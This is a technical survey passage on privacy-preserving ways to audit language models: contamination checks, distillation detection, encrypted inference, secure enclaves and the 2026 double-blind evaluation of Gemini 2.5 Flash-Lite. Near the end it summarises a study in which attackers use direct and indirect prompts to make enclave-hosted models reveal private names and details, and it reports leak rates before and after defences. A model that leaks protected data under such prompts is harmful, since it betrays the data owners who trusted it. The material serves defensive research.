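Private overlap checks already have a use in federated learning, where several data owners train a model together but each trains on its own data and shares only changes to the model. If two owners hold the same record, the model trains on it twice, which wastes computing power and makes the model more likely to memorise the record. In 2025, Aydin Abadi, Vishnu Asutosh Dasu and Sumanta Sarkar published a scheme in which owners pair up, find their common records by private set intersection, and remove one copy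 of each. If an owner loses its connection, the others may have to start again.

*Deduplication-while-Training* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses two servers so that owners can join or leave at any time. The first, a key server, holds a secret power k. An owner hashes a record, hides the hash by raising it to a random power, and has the key server raise the result to the power k. The owner then removes the random power, which leaves a tag that is the same for every owner of that record. The second server compares the tags and chooses one owner to train on each record.

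Finding the duplicates among 10,240 records from a collection of haiku, held by ten owners, took 2.95 seconds. Tags and control messages came to 38.6 MB, or about 3.8 KB per record. The system finds only exact duplicates. Wang and colleagues say others could substitute a fuzzy method, but they didn't test one.

This arrangement suits cooperating hospitals better than it suits rival developers. The second server learns how much every pair of owners has in common. If it colluded with the key server, the two could make tags for guessed records and look for matches. The design also assumes honest owners, because an owner who submits a guessed record can learn from the server's reply that someone else has it.

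The prototype's tags also rely on an elliptic curve close in size to those Valsorda suspects are broken or badly weakened. If he is right, a server that knows one record and its tag could work out k and then test guesses against all its stored tags.

### A two-stage contamination check

An auditor can combine a fast filter with exact edit distance. *Secure approximation of edit distance on genomic data* (Aziz et al., 2017) presents these two parts as separate methods for genomes. In the first, a researcher with a query sequence and an owner of genome records use private set intersection to find the shingles (short overlapping substrings) they share, and the owner returns the records with the most matches. In the second, the parties compute edit distance with garbled circuits, but only in a band around the diagonal of the dynamic-programming table.

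Their shingle method isn't suitable for an audit as it stands, because the data owner learns which shingles matched. The design below keeps the filter's results hidden from both sides:

1. **Filter.** The auditor calculates 32 MinHash keys for each of its 1,000 questions, and the developer does the same for each of its million passages. The developer stores each passage in an encrypted lookup table under its 32 keys. The protocol looks up all 32,000 of the auditor's keys and splits every result into two random-looking shares, one for each party. A matching key produces shares of a passage, and any other key produces shares of random characters. Neither party can tell which it has.
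2. **Compare.** The parties run secure edit distance on all 32,000 results, using a fixed 10% band. Random characters are practically certain to fall outside the limit. The yes-or-no answers stay hidden.
3. **Count.** For each question, the protocol checks whether any of its 32 answers is yes. It then adds up the questions that have a near-copy and gives the total to the auditor.

Yang and colleagues use the kind of lookup needed in stage 1 as part of their fuzzy protocol, but their entries are much shorter than a passage of text.

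The following estimates assume 1,000-character passages and 256 bytes per cell, which is what Zhu and Huang's method needs for DNA. Ordinary text would need somewhat more bytes per cell.

| Stage | Work | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 32 million table entries | 32 GB |
| Compare | 32,000 edit distances in a 10% band | 820 GB |
| Count | One total | About 1 MB |

The total is about 0.85 TB of data, while comparing every pair in the same band would require 26 petabytes. Computing the edit distances would take about 80 minutes at Zhu and Huang's speed, and sending the data at 1 gigabit per second would take almost two hours. A large developer could afford an audit of this size, and a well-funded auditor probably could too.

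The lookup table can hold only one passage under each key, so common boilerplate could displace a real match. If the developer chooses at random when several passages share a key, a close copy is unlikely to lose all 32 of its places in the table. The developer must also cut its documents so that a passage begins wherever a copied question might begin. Starting a passage at every sentence, or roughly every 100 characters, would produce ten million passages from a million 1,000-character documents. The table would grow to 320 GB, but the number of edit distances would stay the same.

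### What the filter would leak

Most of the 32,000 results are random characters, and comparing them wastes nearly all of the 820 GB. If only 100 results were real passages and the parties could see which, they would need just 100 comparisons and 2.6 GB. But showing them which results are real would reveal much of what the protocol is meant to hide.

A developer that saw which of its passages had passed the filter would know roughly what the secret questions contain. It could then use those passages to train its next model, or delete them before the next audit.

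The auditor would learn which questions probably have near-copies, even though it is entitled only to the total. It could also count the matching keys for each question to estimate similarity. If 13 of the 32 match, the Jaccard similarity is about 0.8. An auditor could reconstruct parts of the developer's text by submitting invented questions and watching the count change, much as it could from exact distances.

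*PrivacyGo* provides some evidence that extra keys make such leaks worse. In its attack on Private-ID, the Meta protocol mentioned earlier, the share of successful guesses about who was in the other party's data rose from 2.5% to 6.6% when the records had four identifiers. The dataset contained customers instead of documents, so the rates may not carry over, but an item with 32 keys gives an attacker many more matches to use.

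Revealing only the number of candidates would be much safer than revealing which they are. Yang and colleagues describe a 2023 protocol for matching records about the same people that takes this approach, leaking the number of comparisons it makes. In an audit, the parties would have to treat that number as a second result and count it against their query budget, unless they ran a fixed 32,000 comparisons.

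### Cheating and very large collections

The estimates assume honest-but-curious parties. Cut-and-choose can protect the edit distances from a cheating developer, but takes about five times the resources in a large batch. The lookup table is harder to protect. A developer could fill part of it with junk, and the auditor would find no match for the affected passages. Yang and colleagues say it is still unclear how to check such a table efficiently for correctness. Until someone solves that problem, the filter is the weakest part of the design, even if the developer has committed to its files and left none out.

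The other difficulty is the size of the lookup table. A training set of ten trillion tokens has about 40 trillion characters, or 400 billion passages if each sentence is a passage. The table would then take 13 petabytes. Storing a 16-byte passage number instead of the text would reduce it to about 200 terabytes, but the parties would need another private lookup to fetch the text of each candidate.

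They could instead check only the sources most likely to contain test questions, such as exam sites, code repositories and mathematics forums. If these made up 1% of the data, the smaller table would take about 2 TB, but the auditor would have to rely on the developer to identify those files.

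## Comparing model outputs and scoring secret tests

A store of model outputs is tiny compared with a training set, so comparing outputs doesn't require petabytes of lookup tables. Task 3 combines two very different jobs. Owners who already have their models' outputs only need to compare texts. But for an auditor to put secret questions to a private model, the parties must run the whole model under encryption.

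### Same meaning, different letters

Suppose a user asks three models whether a bridge is safe, and they answer "it is safe", "no danger" and "it is unsafe". Turning "it is safe" into "no danger" takes nine character edits, one fewer than the maximum of ten, while turning it into "it is unsafe" takes two. By edit distance, the first answer is therefore much closer to the one that contradicts it than to the one that agrees with it.

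Edit distance can still detect near-verbatim copying, such as when a company secretly resells another's model. But two models that learned the same thing will usually word it differently, so the parties need another measure to compare what the models learned.

Two owners can compare their models' multiple-choice answers by running both models on the same 1,000 questions and encoding each answer, A to D, as two bits. Counting the matches takes little computation, but two models that each get 90% right must agree at least 80% of the time. Counting how often they choose the same wrong answer is more informative. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, two such models would do this on about three of the 1,000 questions. A garbled circuit for this count needs a few thousand non-free gates, about as many as 100 cells of an edit-distance table. A high count doesn't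 prove copying, because a misleading question can lead unrelated models to the same mistake.

Another option is embedding distance. If the parties agree on a public embedding model, each can run it on its own texts and enter only the resulting numbers into the secure computation. For 1,000 pairs of answers and 768 numbers per answer, that takes 768,000 multiplications, which is easily manageable. The parties should reveal only the average similarity, because Rahimi and colleagues needed only about 50 scores to reconstruct a list of 512 numbers.

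However, a party could submit invented numbers instead of its texts' real embeddings. To prevent this, the protocol would have to run the embedding model itself. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) does this to choose a suitable model for a user's private prompt. It describes the overhead of applying secure computation directly as "prohibitive", so it optimises both the embedding step and the search for the nearest match.

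The parties can also measure how much probability one model assigns to the other model's answers. This requires running a model on the other side's text, so the comparison is simple only if one side is willing to show its text.

### Which model taught which

Output similarity matters most in disputes over distillation, where a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether output similarity can identify the teacher. OpenAI, which has an interest in the subject, employs one of the six researchers and helped fund the work.

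They trained 24 small models on answers from three larger ones and kept the 19 that improved. Each measure then had to pick the right teacher from four candidates, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table shows how often each measure was right:

| Measure | Llama 3.3 70B as teacher | Qwen3-8B as teacher | GPT-OSS-120B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word runs | 100% | 33% | 0% |
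| Embedding similarity | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Probability the student gives to the teacher's answers | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, compared with an earlier version of the student | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last measure accounts for the fact that some text is easy for any model to predict. Suppose an earlier version of a student, called the reference, had a loss of 1.1 on teacher A's answers and 1.9 on teacher B's, and the student now has losses of 1.0 and 1.4. Training lowered the loss by 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so B is the more likely teacher, even though the student's loss is lower on A's answers. The score for each teacher is ℓ<sub>R</sub> − ℓ<sub>S</sub>, the reference's loss minus the student's.

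The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 among ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models whose makers had openly used its answers. But picking the most likely teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether the list contains the teacher. To decide that, Rawat and colleagues set a threshold on the gap between the top two candidates. When they tested the threshold on a teacher they hadn't used to set it, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After they removed the true teacher from the list, their significance test still identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

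The method also depends on access to the teacher's reasoning. When only R1's final answers were used, identification of its students fell from 100% to zero. Many closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning. Their owners have the full text, but showing it to a suspected copier would provide excellent training data for distillation. A comparison in that case has to keep both the text and the student model private.

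If the teacher's answers are not secret, the suspected developer can calculate the probabilities itself. A zero-knowledge proof like that of Liang and colleagues could show that the developer used the model it committed to. The auditor would also need evidence that the reference is a real earlier version, because a false one could change the result.

### What the accusations rest on

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send over 16 million prompts to its Claude models. In June it accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign yet. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports these accusations and quotes a Chinese expert who calls distillation a widely used technique for compressing models.

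US agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in an advisory on September 8. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that US companies also use distillation. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 30 that OpenAI had since accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. According to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026), the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector.

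Rawat and colleagues note that developers mostly detect distillation from account records and IP addresses. Such records can show who asked the questions, but not whether anyone trained on the answers. A similarity test can suggest that a model learned from those answers, though it doesn't show how the developer got them.

Private set intersection could connect the two kinds of evidence. The accuser would enter the answers it sent to suspicious accounts, and the accused would enter its training data. At PrivacyGo's speed, matching 16 million records on each side would take about a quarter of an hour. Two models rarely write the same long answer by chance, so even a few exact matches would show that the accuser's outputs were in the data. A guilty developer could omit those outputs, unless it had committed to its data beforehand.

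### Innocent explanations

Two models may be similar because both were trained on the same web pages. Comparing a student model with its earlier version removes much of this effect, since the earlier version was usually trained on many of the same pages. The comparison doesn't remove the effect of newer pages, which may include chatbot answers that users posted online.

A student may also have learned from a public dataset that contains the teacher's answers. One of the seven models in the R1 test, s1.1-32B, was trained on such a dataset. A developer that downloaded the dataset could produce a model resembling R1 without ever prompting R1. Very little exposure may be enough, since in one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments the right teacher already ranked first after 32 training examples. A positive result is therefore weak evidence of copying on an industrial scale. But the student trained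 on those examples last, and a few answers among trillions of tokens would probably be harder to detect.

An investigator can test the public-dataset explanation by checking which questions the student trained on. The method in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) has an AUC of 0.855 on one public set, so it ranks a question from the set above an unused one 85.5% of the time. The standard methods did slightly worse than chance. If nearly all the flagged questions came from one public dataset, that would support the developer's account.

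Developers also build on each other's models openly. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers whose products use Chinese open models. A developer may also have bought conversations from third parties, which is less innocent than using a public dataset but doesn't involve fake accounts. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) points to this practice, which model owners find hard to stop.

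This borrowing makes it hard to tell which model influenced which. When Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's own open model, GPT-OSS-120B, the most likely teachers were DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. Both may have learned from OpenAI's earlier o1, so the similarity could have started at OpenAI. The test was also unreliable because the only OpenAI model available as a reference was the very old GPT-2 XL.

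Release dates sometimes help indicate which model was trained on the other's answers. R1 came out between the two QwQ versions, and the later version matched R1 best by a wide margin. That is consistent with Alibaba having trained the later version on R1's answers, but the researchers treat it only as preliminary evidence.

### One layer under encryption

To score a private model on secret questions, the parties have to compute the model itself. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through dozens of layers. The linear parts of a layer multiply these numbers by weights and add them up. The non-linear parts apply functions whose graphs aren't straight lines. Without them, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

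Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecMoE*, build on a common two-party method that uses homomorphic encryption for the linear parts and secret sharing for the rest. Suppose the number entering a layer is 5, of which the auditor holds 2 and the developer holds 3, and the developer's secret weight is −4:

1. The auditor encrypts its share, 2, and sends it to the developer.
2. Without decrypting it, the developer adds 3, multiplies by −4 and subtracts a random number, 11. It sends back the encrypted result.
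3. The auditor decrypts this and gets −31, while the developer keeps 11. The two shares add up to −20, which is 5 × −4.
4. Suppose the non-linear function replaces negative numbers with 0. Neither party can tell from its own share whether the total is negative, so they run a small secure comparison. It gives them new shares of 0, such as 8 and −8, which they take into the next layer.

Real protocols wrap numbers around at a fixed limit, so a single share reveals nothing. They also must compute harder non-linear functions that involve exponentials and division. They typically replace each function with a few simple polynomials that cover different ranges, and use secure comparisons to select the right one.

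With fully homomorphic encryption, the auditor instead encrypts the whole question, and the developer computes every layer without further contact. This encryption allows only addition and multiplication, so polynomials must replace all non-linear functions. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* that a wider range of inputs requires a more complex polynomial. Language models produce a few extremely large values, so the researchers transform the weights beforehand to spread those values out.

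The auditor is therefore scoring an approximation of the model. *FESC* (2026) defines its security guarantee for the approximated model, and lets the parties learn the architecture, the length of the text and the timing. A good approximation hardly changes the score. In 13 tests of small models in *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. But a poor approximation can make the score much worse. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier method more than doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

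### What TRUCE measured

Cryptographers tested a private model on private data before their methods could handle large language models. Microsoft's *EzPC* describes a trial with a 7-million-parameter model that finds lung disease in X-rays. Each image took 15 minutes, about 3,000 times as long as without protection, and all 500 took five days. The trial cost less than $100.

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, applied later EzPC technology to language models. Their platform lets the owners of a model and a test choose whom to trust:

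- The model's owner receives the questions and promises not to train on them.
- The test's owner runs the model itself, which requires open weights.
- A third party receives both.
- A secure enclave receives both in encrypted form.
- The two owners use cryptography and trust neither each other nor anyone else with their data.

The researchers compared the last three options on Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, using 5,153 test items:

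| Arrangement | Time per item | Data sent for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Third party | 0.053 seconds | 26 GB |
| Secure enclave | 0.054 seconds | 26 GB |
| Cryptography | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 GB |

With cryptography, the whole test would take about 18 hours instead of five minutes. The two machines had a connection of 24 gigabits per second, but at 1 gigabit per second, sending the data alone would take 18 days. The cryptographic method also assumes that both owners follow the protocol, and it reveals the model's architecture to both. The enclave added only 1% to the running time, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that processor enclaves reduced throughput by less than 10% on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

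### Speeds in 2025 and 2026

Most research still uses much smaller models. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, finds that most tests of cryptographic inference stop at models about the size of BERT. But several groups have now run models with eight billion parameters, including those behind *Cerium* (2025) and You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*. The table shows how long each system took to process one input and produce the first token of output:

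| System | Model | Input | Processors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cerium* | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 8 B200s | 43 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 8 H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 64 tokens | 2 RTX PRO 6000s | 10.6 seconds |

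All but the last use fully homomorphic encryption. Without encryption, a single B200 takes 0.02 seconds, so *Cerium* was about 2,000 times slower even with eight times as many processors.

Ma and colleagues' system is faster because two servers exchange messages and use keys made in advance. Each question uses up 160 GB of keys, so 1,000 questions would need 160 TB. The design assumes that a dealer makes the keys honestly. An auditor and a developer could run one server each, but they would have to find such a dealer or use another protocol in the dealer's place. The basic version protects only the questions and treats the model's weights as public, although the system can also work with weights split into shares.

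These times are for reading a question, which is enough for a multiple-choice test because the model can answer with one token. A longer answer requires another pass through the model for each additional token. Yu and colleagues explain that homomorphic encryption is inefficient at this because each encrypted value has room for thousands of numbers, which a whole prompt can fill but a single token often can't. Non-linear functions take more than 70% of the time, and they made generation 1.5 to 2.1 times faster by handling some of these functions with a second encryption scheme.

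### From eight billion parameters to the frontier

The leading US developers don't publish the sizes of their models. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, 84 times as many as Llama 3 8B. Shen and colleagues estimate that the gap between private inference and practical models is up to a hundredfold.

R1 uses a mixture-of-experts design, which greatly reduces computation in ordinary use by activating only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Under encryption, a developer who can see which experts the model activates learns something about the auditor's question. Running all the experts hides the choice but requires the computation that the design normally avoids.

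Shen and colleagues hide the choice of expert with an encrypted list. If a layer has four experts and the token needs the third, the list is (0, 0, 1, 0). The developer multiplies each expert's weights by the matching entry and adds up the results, which gives an encrypted copy of the third expert's weights. The developer then runs only that expert, without knowing which one it is. This let them make a model 63 times larger while increasing its running time only 15-fold, but their models were still far smaller than R1.

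The table below estimates what cryptography alone can currently do. The R1 estimate assumes that time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The estimate for written answers uses R1's average length on one set of reasoning questions, about 5,100 words or 6,800 tokens. It assumes that generating each token takes as much work as processing a 16-token input, which took Ma and colleagues 6.2 seconds and 83 GB of keys.

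| Task | Time and resources |
|---|---|
| Compare 1,000 pairs of existing answers by choice or embedding | Probably seconds to minutes on ordinary machines |
| Score an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 short multiple-choice questions | 7 hours on eight H100s |
| Score a model the size of R1 on the same questions | 25 days on eight H100s, if they had enough memory |
| Get one long, reasoned answer from an 8-billion-parameter model | 12 hours and 565 TB of keys |

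Only the first two tasks are practical now. A well-funded auditor might be able to afford the third, but nobody has shown that it works at that size. The last is impractical, which rules out most current tests of advanced ability because they let a model reason at length before it answers.

The estimates also assume honest-but-curious parties. With fully homomorphic encryption, a cheating developer still sees only encrypted questions, so the test should stay secret as long as the auditor gives no feedback. But the developer could answer with a stronger model than the one it releases, and the auditor couldn't tell from the answers alone.

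## Secure enclaves and supervised access as substitutes

An eight-billion-parameter model takes about 12 hours to write one long answer under encryption. Inside a secure enclave, it can run at close to its usual speed because the processor works on unencrypted data while the hardware blocks outside access to it. This gives the parties nearly what a trusted accountant would, as long as they trust the companies that make and run the machine.

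### How an enclave replaces the accountant

The manufacturer of an enclave chip burns secret numbers into it, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. As Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain, the manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. An auditor and a developer can then compare their data as follows:

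1. The enclave starts, and the chip creates a temporary key that encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The cloud company that owns the machine can copy the memory but can't read it.
2. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next, from the firmware up to the program that compares the data. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs an attestation report that contains the measurements, the public encryption key and a random number that the auditor has just sent.
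4. The auditor checks the signature, the random number (which shows that the report is new) and every measurement. The developer does the same with its own report.
5. If everything matches, both sides encrypt their data for the enclave and send them. The enclave runs the program, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

The public key has to be in the report because the cloud company could otherwise forward a genuine report from an enclave and collect the data on a different machine.

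A measurement is a hash, so the auditor also needs to know which software produces it. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, anyone can compile the code into an identical file and calculate its hash. The auditor can leave this work to others, since one honest person who publishes a different value is enough to expose a substituted program.

An enclave gives strong protection against a party that tampers with the comparison. If a developer alters the program, the program's measurement changes and the auditor withholds its questions. However, whoever rents the enclave can switch it off at any time, so that party may still be able to take its result and quit before the other side gets one.

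Enclaves also make large text comparisons much easier. Comparing 1,000 questions with a million passages in a 10% band means filling about 100 trillion cells in edit-distance tables. If a processor core fills a billion cells per second, 32 cores would finish in under an hour. With garbled circuits, the same job would generate 26 petabytes of network traffic, which is why the earlier design needed a filter that could miss some copies.

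### What the parties have to trust

The privacy of a two-party protocol depends on a hard mathematical problem and on software that each party runs on its own machines. With an enclave, privacy depends mostly on trusting other companies.

The chip maker is the hardest party to avoid trusting. If the secrets in its chips leak, or if it mishandles the keys behind its certificates, an attacker could forge an attestation report. The lowest layers of software, such as the processor's microcode, are also closed, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard to use them to target one victim.

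They argue that a cloud company could break an enclave only by colluding with the chip maker, but the company also has physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reports that published physical attacks work against current Intel and AMD enclaves and undermine Nvidia's attestation, and that Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside their threat model.

Finally, the parties have to trust all the software inside the enclave. Attestation shows which program is running, but that program may be unsafe. For example, if its makers left remote login switched on, an administrator could change the code after the chip signed the attestation report. A flaw in the operating system could also expose both sides' data.

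### Approving code that neither side can read

Two parties who want to compute an edit distance in an enclave can agree on a short public program. Agreeing on a program for a model evaluation is harder, because both the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's grading code may contain trade secrets. Neither side wants to approve code it can't inspect, since that code could send its data out of the enclave.

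Trask and colleagues' solution relies on secret code being made up of elementary operations that aren't secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. Each side may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts may use only operations from an agreed allow-list, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that they do. If no operation on the list can reach the network, the evaluator knows that the hidden code can't send the evaluator's questions anywhere.

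The parties also have to limit the size of the result, because grading code that only does arithmetic could still copy some of the model's weights into its output. A dishonest garbler can similarly copy part of a document into the number reported as the edit distance.

### The evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists four partners: OpenMined, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026.

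The evaluators ran two tests, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI went first, using unreleased MLCommons prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute then used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

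The model ran on Google Cloud, in a virtual machine with Intel's memory encryption and one Nvidia H100 processor in its confidential mode. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the uploads and approvals. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner gathers its weights and code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and grading code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
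2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each party can upload a fake version of its model or test, which the other uses for development.
5. Each party uploads its real data and its code, with redactions if necessary.
6. Each party reviews the other's redacted code and approves it.
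7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

In the first test, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and graded them itself. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Google received a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, but that the partners published no safety score. The pilot is therefore evidence that the procedure works, but the public can't use it to judge how safe the model is. AVERI says it took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using models from several companies, including Google DeepMind.

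### Google's place in the chain of trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the design in several ways. Google's code for Gemini uses proprietary functions, and rewriting it with only open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect or allow-list all the code, and knowingly accepted this.

The operating system's source code is open and Google publishes the expected measurements. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

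These gaps matter more because Google, the company under test, owned both the model and the cloud. The argument that a cloud company is unlikely to collude with a chip maker is most convincing when the cloud company has no interest in the data. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, who all work at Google or Google DeepMind, write in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) that GPU enclaves such as the H100's also lack the protection for data in memory that processor enclaves have.

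Isaac and colleagues state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is true if the uninspected code, the operating system and the attestation service all work as Google describes. The pilot should protect well against accidents, such as a log of test prompts ending up in a training set. It gives an evaluator much less assurance against a developer determined to read the prompts. A neutral cloud company and an independent attestation service would help, but the developer would then have to let its weights leave its own infrastructure.

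### Contracts take longer than computing

The 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which used GPT-2 and public data, separated roles better in one respect, because it ran on Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft and Nvidia handled the attestation. But Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used only five rows of data.

In that trial, writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds of this, or about 4%.

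The Gemini team reached the same conclusion using real secrets. They cite Nvidia's figure of under 5% for the enclave's computing overhead and identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Faster chips won't help much with either, but standard contracts and a reusable library of approved code might. Demand for these is likely to grow. MINT Research reports that an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 2028.

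Larger models may make computing a bottleneck again. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one H100, which has 80 GB of memory. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 would need at least nine H100s. The developer would have to encrypt the connections between them, and according to the report on the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between processors could reveal information about the model.

### Tying a score to a model

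To stop a developer from answering with a stronger model than the one it releases, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that ties a score to one particular set of weights:

1. **Prepare.** If the model is too large for the audit enclave, the developer first loads it into another one. That enclave compresses the model by rounding its weights, and signs a statement that the small version came from the large one.
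2. **Audit.** The developer uploads its encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads its encrypted test and grading code. The enclave runs the test and publishes the overall score in a public log, together with signed hashes of the weights, the test and the code.
3. **Use.** The developer serves the model to customers from an enclave, which compares the hash of the weights with the log and stops if they don't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score.

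Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B and 500 prompts from each of three public tests. They used Amazon's enclaves, which had to run the model on an ordinary processor.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

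The enclave was 110 times slower than the GPU and cost 48 times as much. The paper gives a cost ratio of 21.7, but based on its own prices, that ratio is for the processor without an enclave. Most of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU. The enclave itself reduced speed by only 10%, though it roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. At this speed, a reasoned answer of 6,800 tokens would take about an hour, a twelfth of the time estimated for cryptography.

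The compressed model got 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the uncompressed one got 58.9%. A developer that audits the compressed model and sells the uncompressed one may therefore publish a score that is several points off. The signed statement in step 1 shows where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the original.

The parties could also repeat the audit on enclaves from several companies, so that users can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false score harder to pass off but puts the secrets at greater risk, because breaking any one enclave is enough to leak them.

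Enclaves also depend on ordinary cryptography to protect data on its way in. The prototype exchanges keys using an elliptic curve of about the size Valsorda distrusts, though Schnabl and colleagues say real systems could use post-quantum methods instead.

### A language model as the accountant

A language model could easily match "find the sum of the first ten odd numbers" with a paraphrase or a French translation, which no measure of shared text could do. Shumailov and colleagues therefore propose using a language model as the trusted third party for tasks too loosely defined to write as a circuit.

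To solve the millionaires' problem, the parties would agree on a model, a prompt that asks which of two numbers is bigger, and a filter that lets out only "first" or "second". For a contamination audit, the prompt could ask whether two texts set the same problem, and the filter could let out only "yes" or "no". The model must keep nothing between runs, the system must enforce fixed rules for inputs and outputs, and both parties must be able to check that these conditions hold. They must also trust the model to do the task well.

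This removes the need for an exact function, the first premise of the edit-distance method, but also removes the security proof. Shumailov and colleagues call the resulting guarantees "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built such a system and measured how much it leaks. They ran three open models with seven to nine billion parameters in an enclave with an H100. The models answered questions about a private document, found the categories that several private sets share, and answered questions from a private database. Attackers tried to make the models reveal names, places and other sensitive details, directly or by asking for descriptions and spellings.

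They added two defences. The first was extra training, in which an adversary disturbs the model's internal activations to make it leak and the model learns not to. The second was a separate model that checks every answer and has it rewritten if it finds a leak. The table shows the share of answers that revealed sensitive details in any form, before and after both defences were added. The ranges cover the three models.

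| Task | Ordinary questions | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private document | 0–2% → 0–2% | 59–100% → 1–3% | 49–66% → 2–5% |
| Common categories | 6–21% → 2–4% | 49–100% → 2–4% | 15–64% → 3–4% |
| Private database | 0–9% → 0–1% | 80–100% → 0–3% | 67–100% → 1–5% |

The enclave worked as intended in every case, even when all the answers leaked, because the secrets left through the agreed output. The extra training was unreliable on its own. For one model, it raised leakage under indirect attacks on the database from 67% to 89%, and only the checking model brought leakage down to 5%.

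Even with the defense, the leak rates are too high to protect against an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one leak. The true rates may also be higher. Duddu and He describe their figures as a lower bound because they counted only sensitive details that an automatic detector had found beforehand. They also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to check the answers and to judge whether the checked answers leaked, so the judge may have missed the same leaks as the checker.

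The defences also take time. A model took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question about a document, the check added 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29.4. Accuracy mostly held up, but one model's score for finding common categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The owner of the machine may also be able to see which records the enclave reads from a database. With an ordinary search, an observer could pick out a relevant record 63% of the time. Duddu and He reduced this to 5% by having the model read every record in a fixed order, but they consider the method too slow for more than 100,000 records. At 1.9 seconds each, reading ten million training files would take 220 days on one machine. The edit-distance comparison described earlier avoids this leak with less extra computation, since it already compares every pair in the same band.

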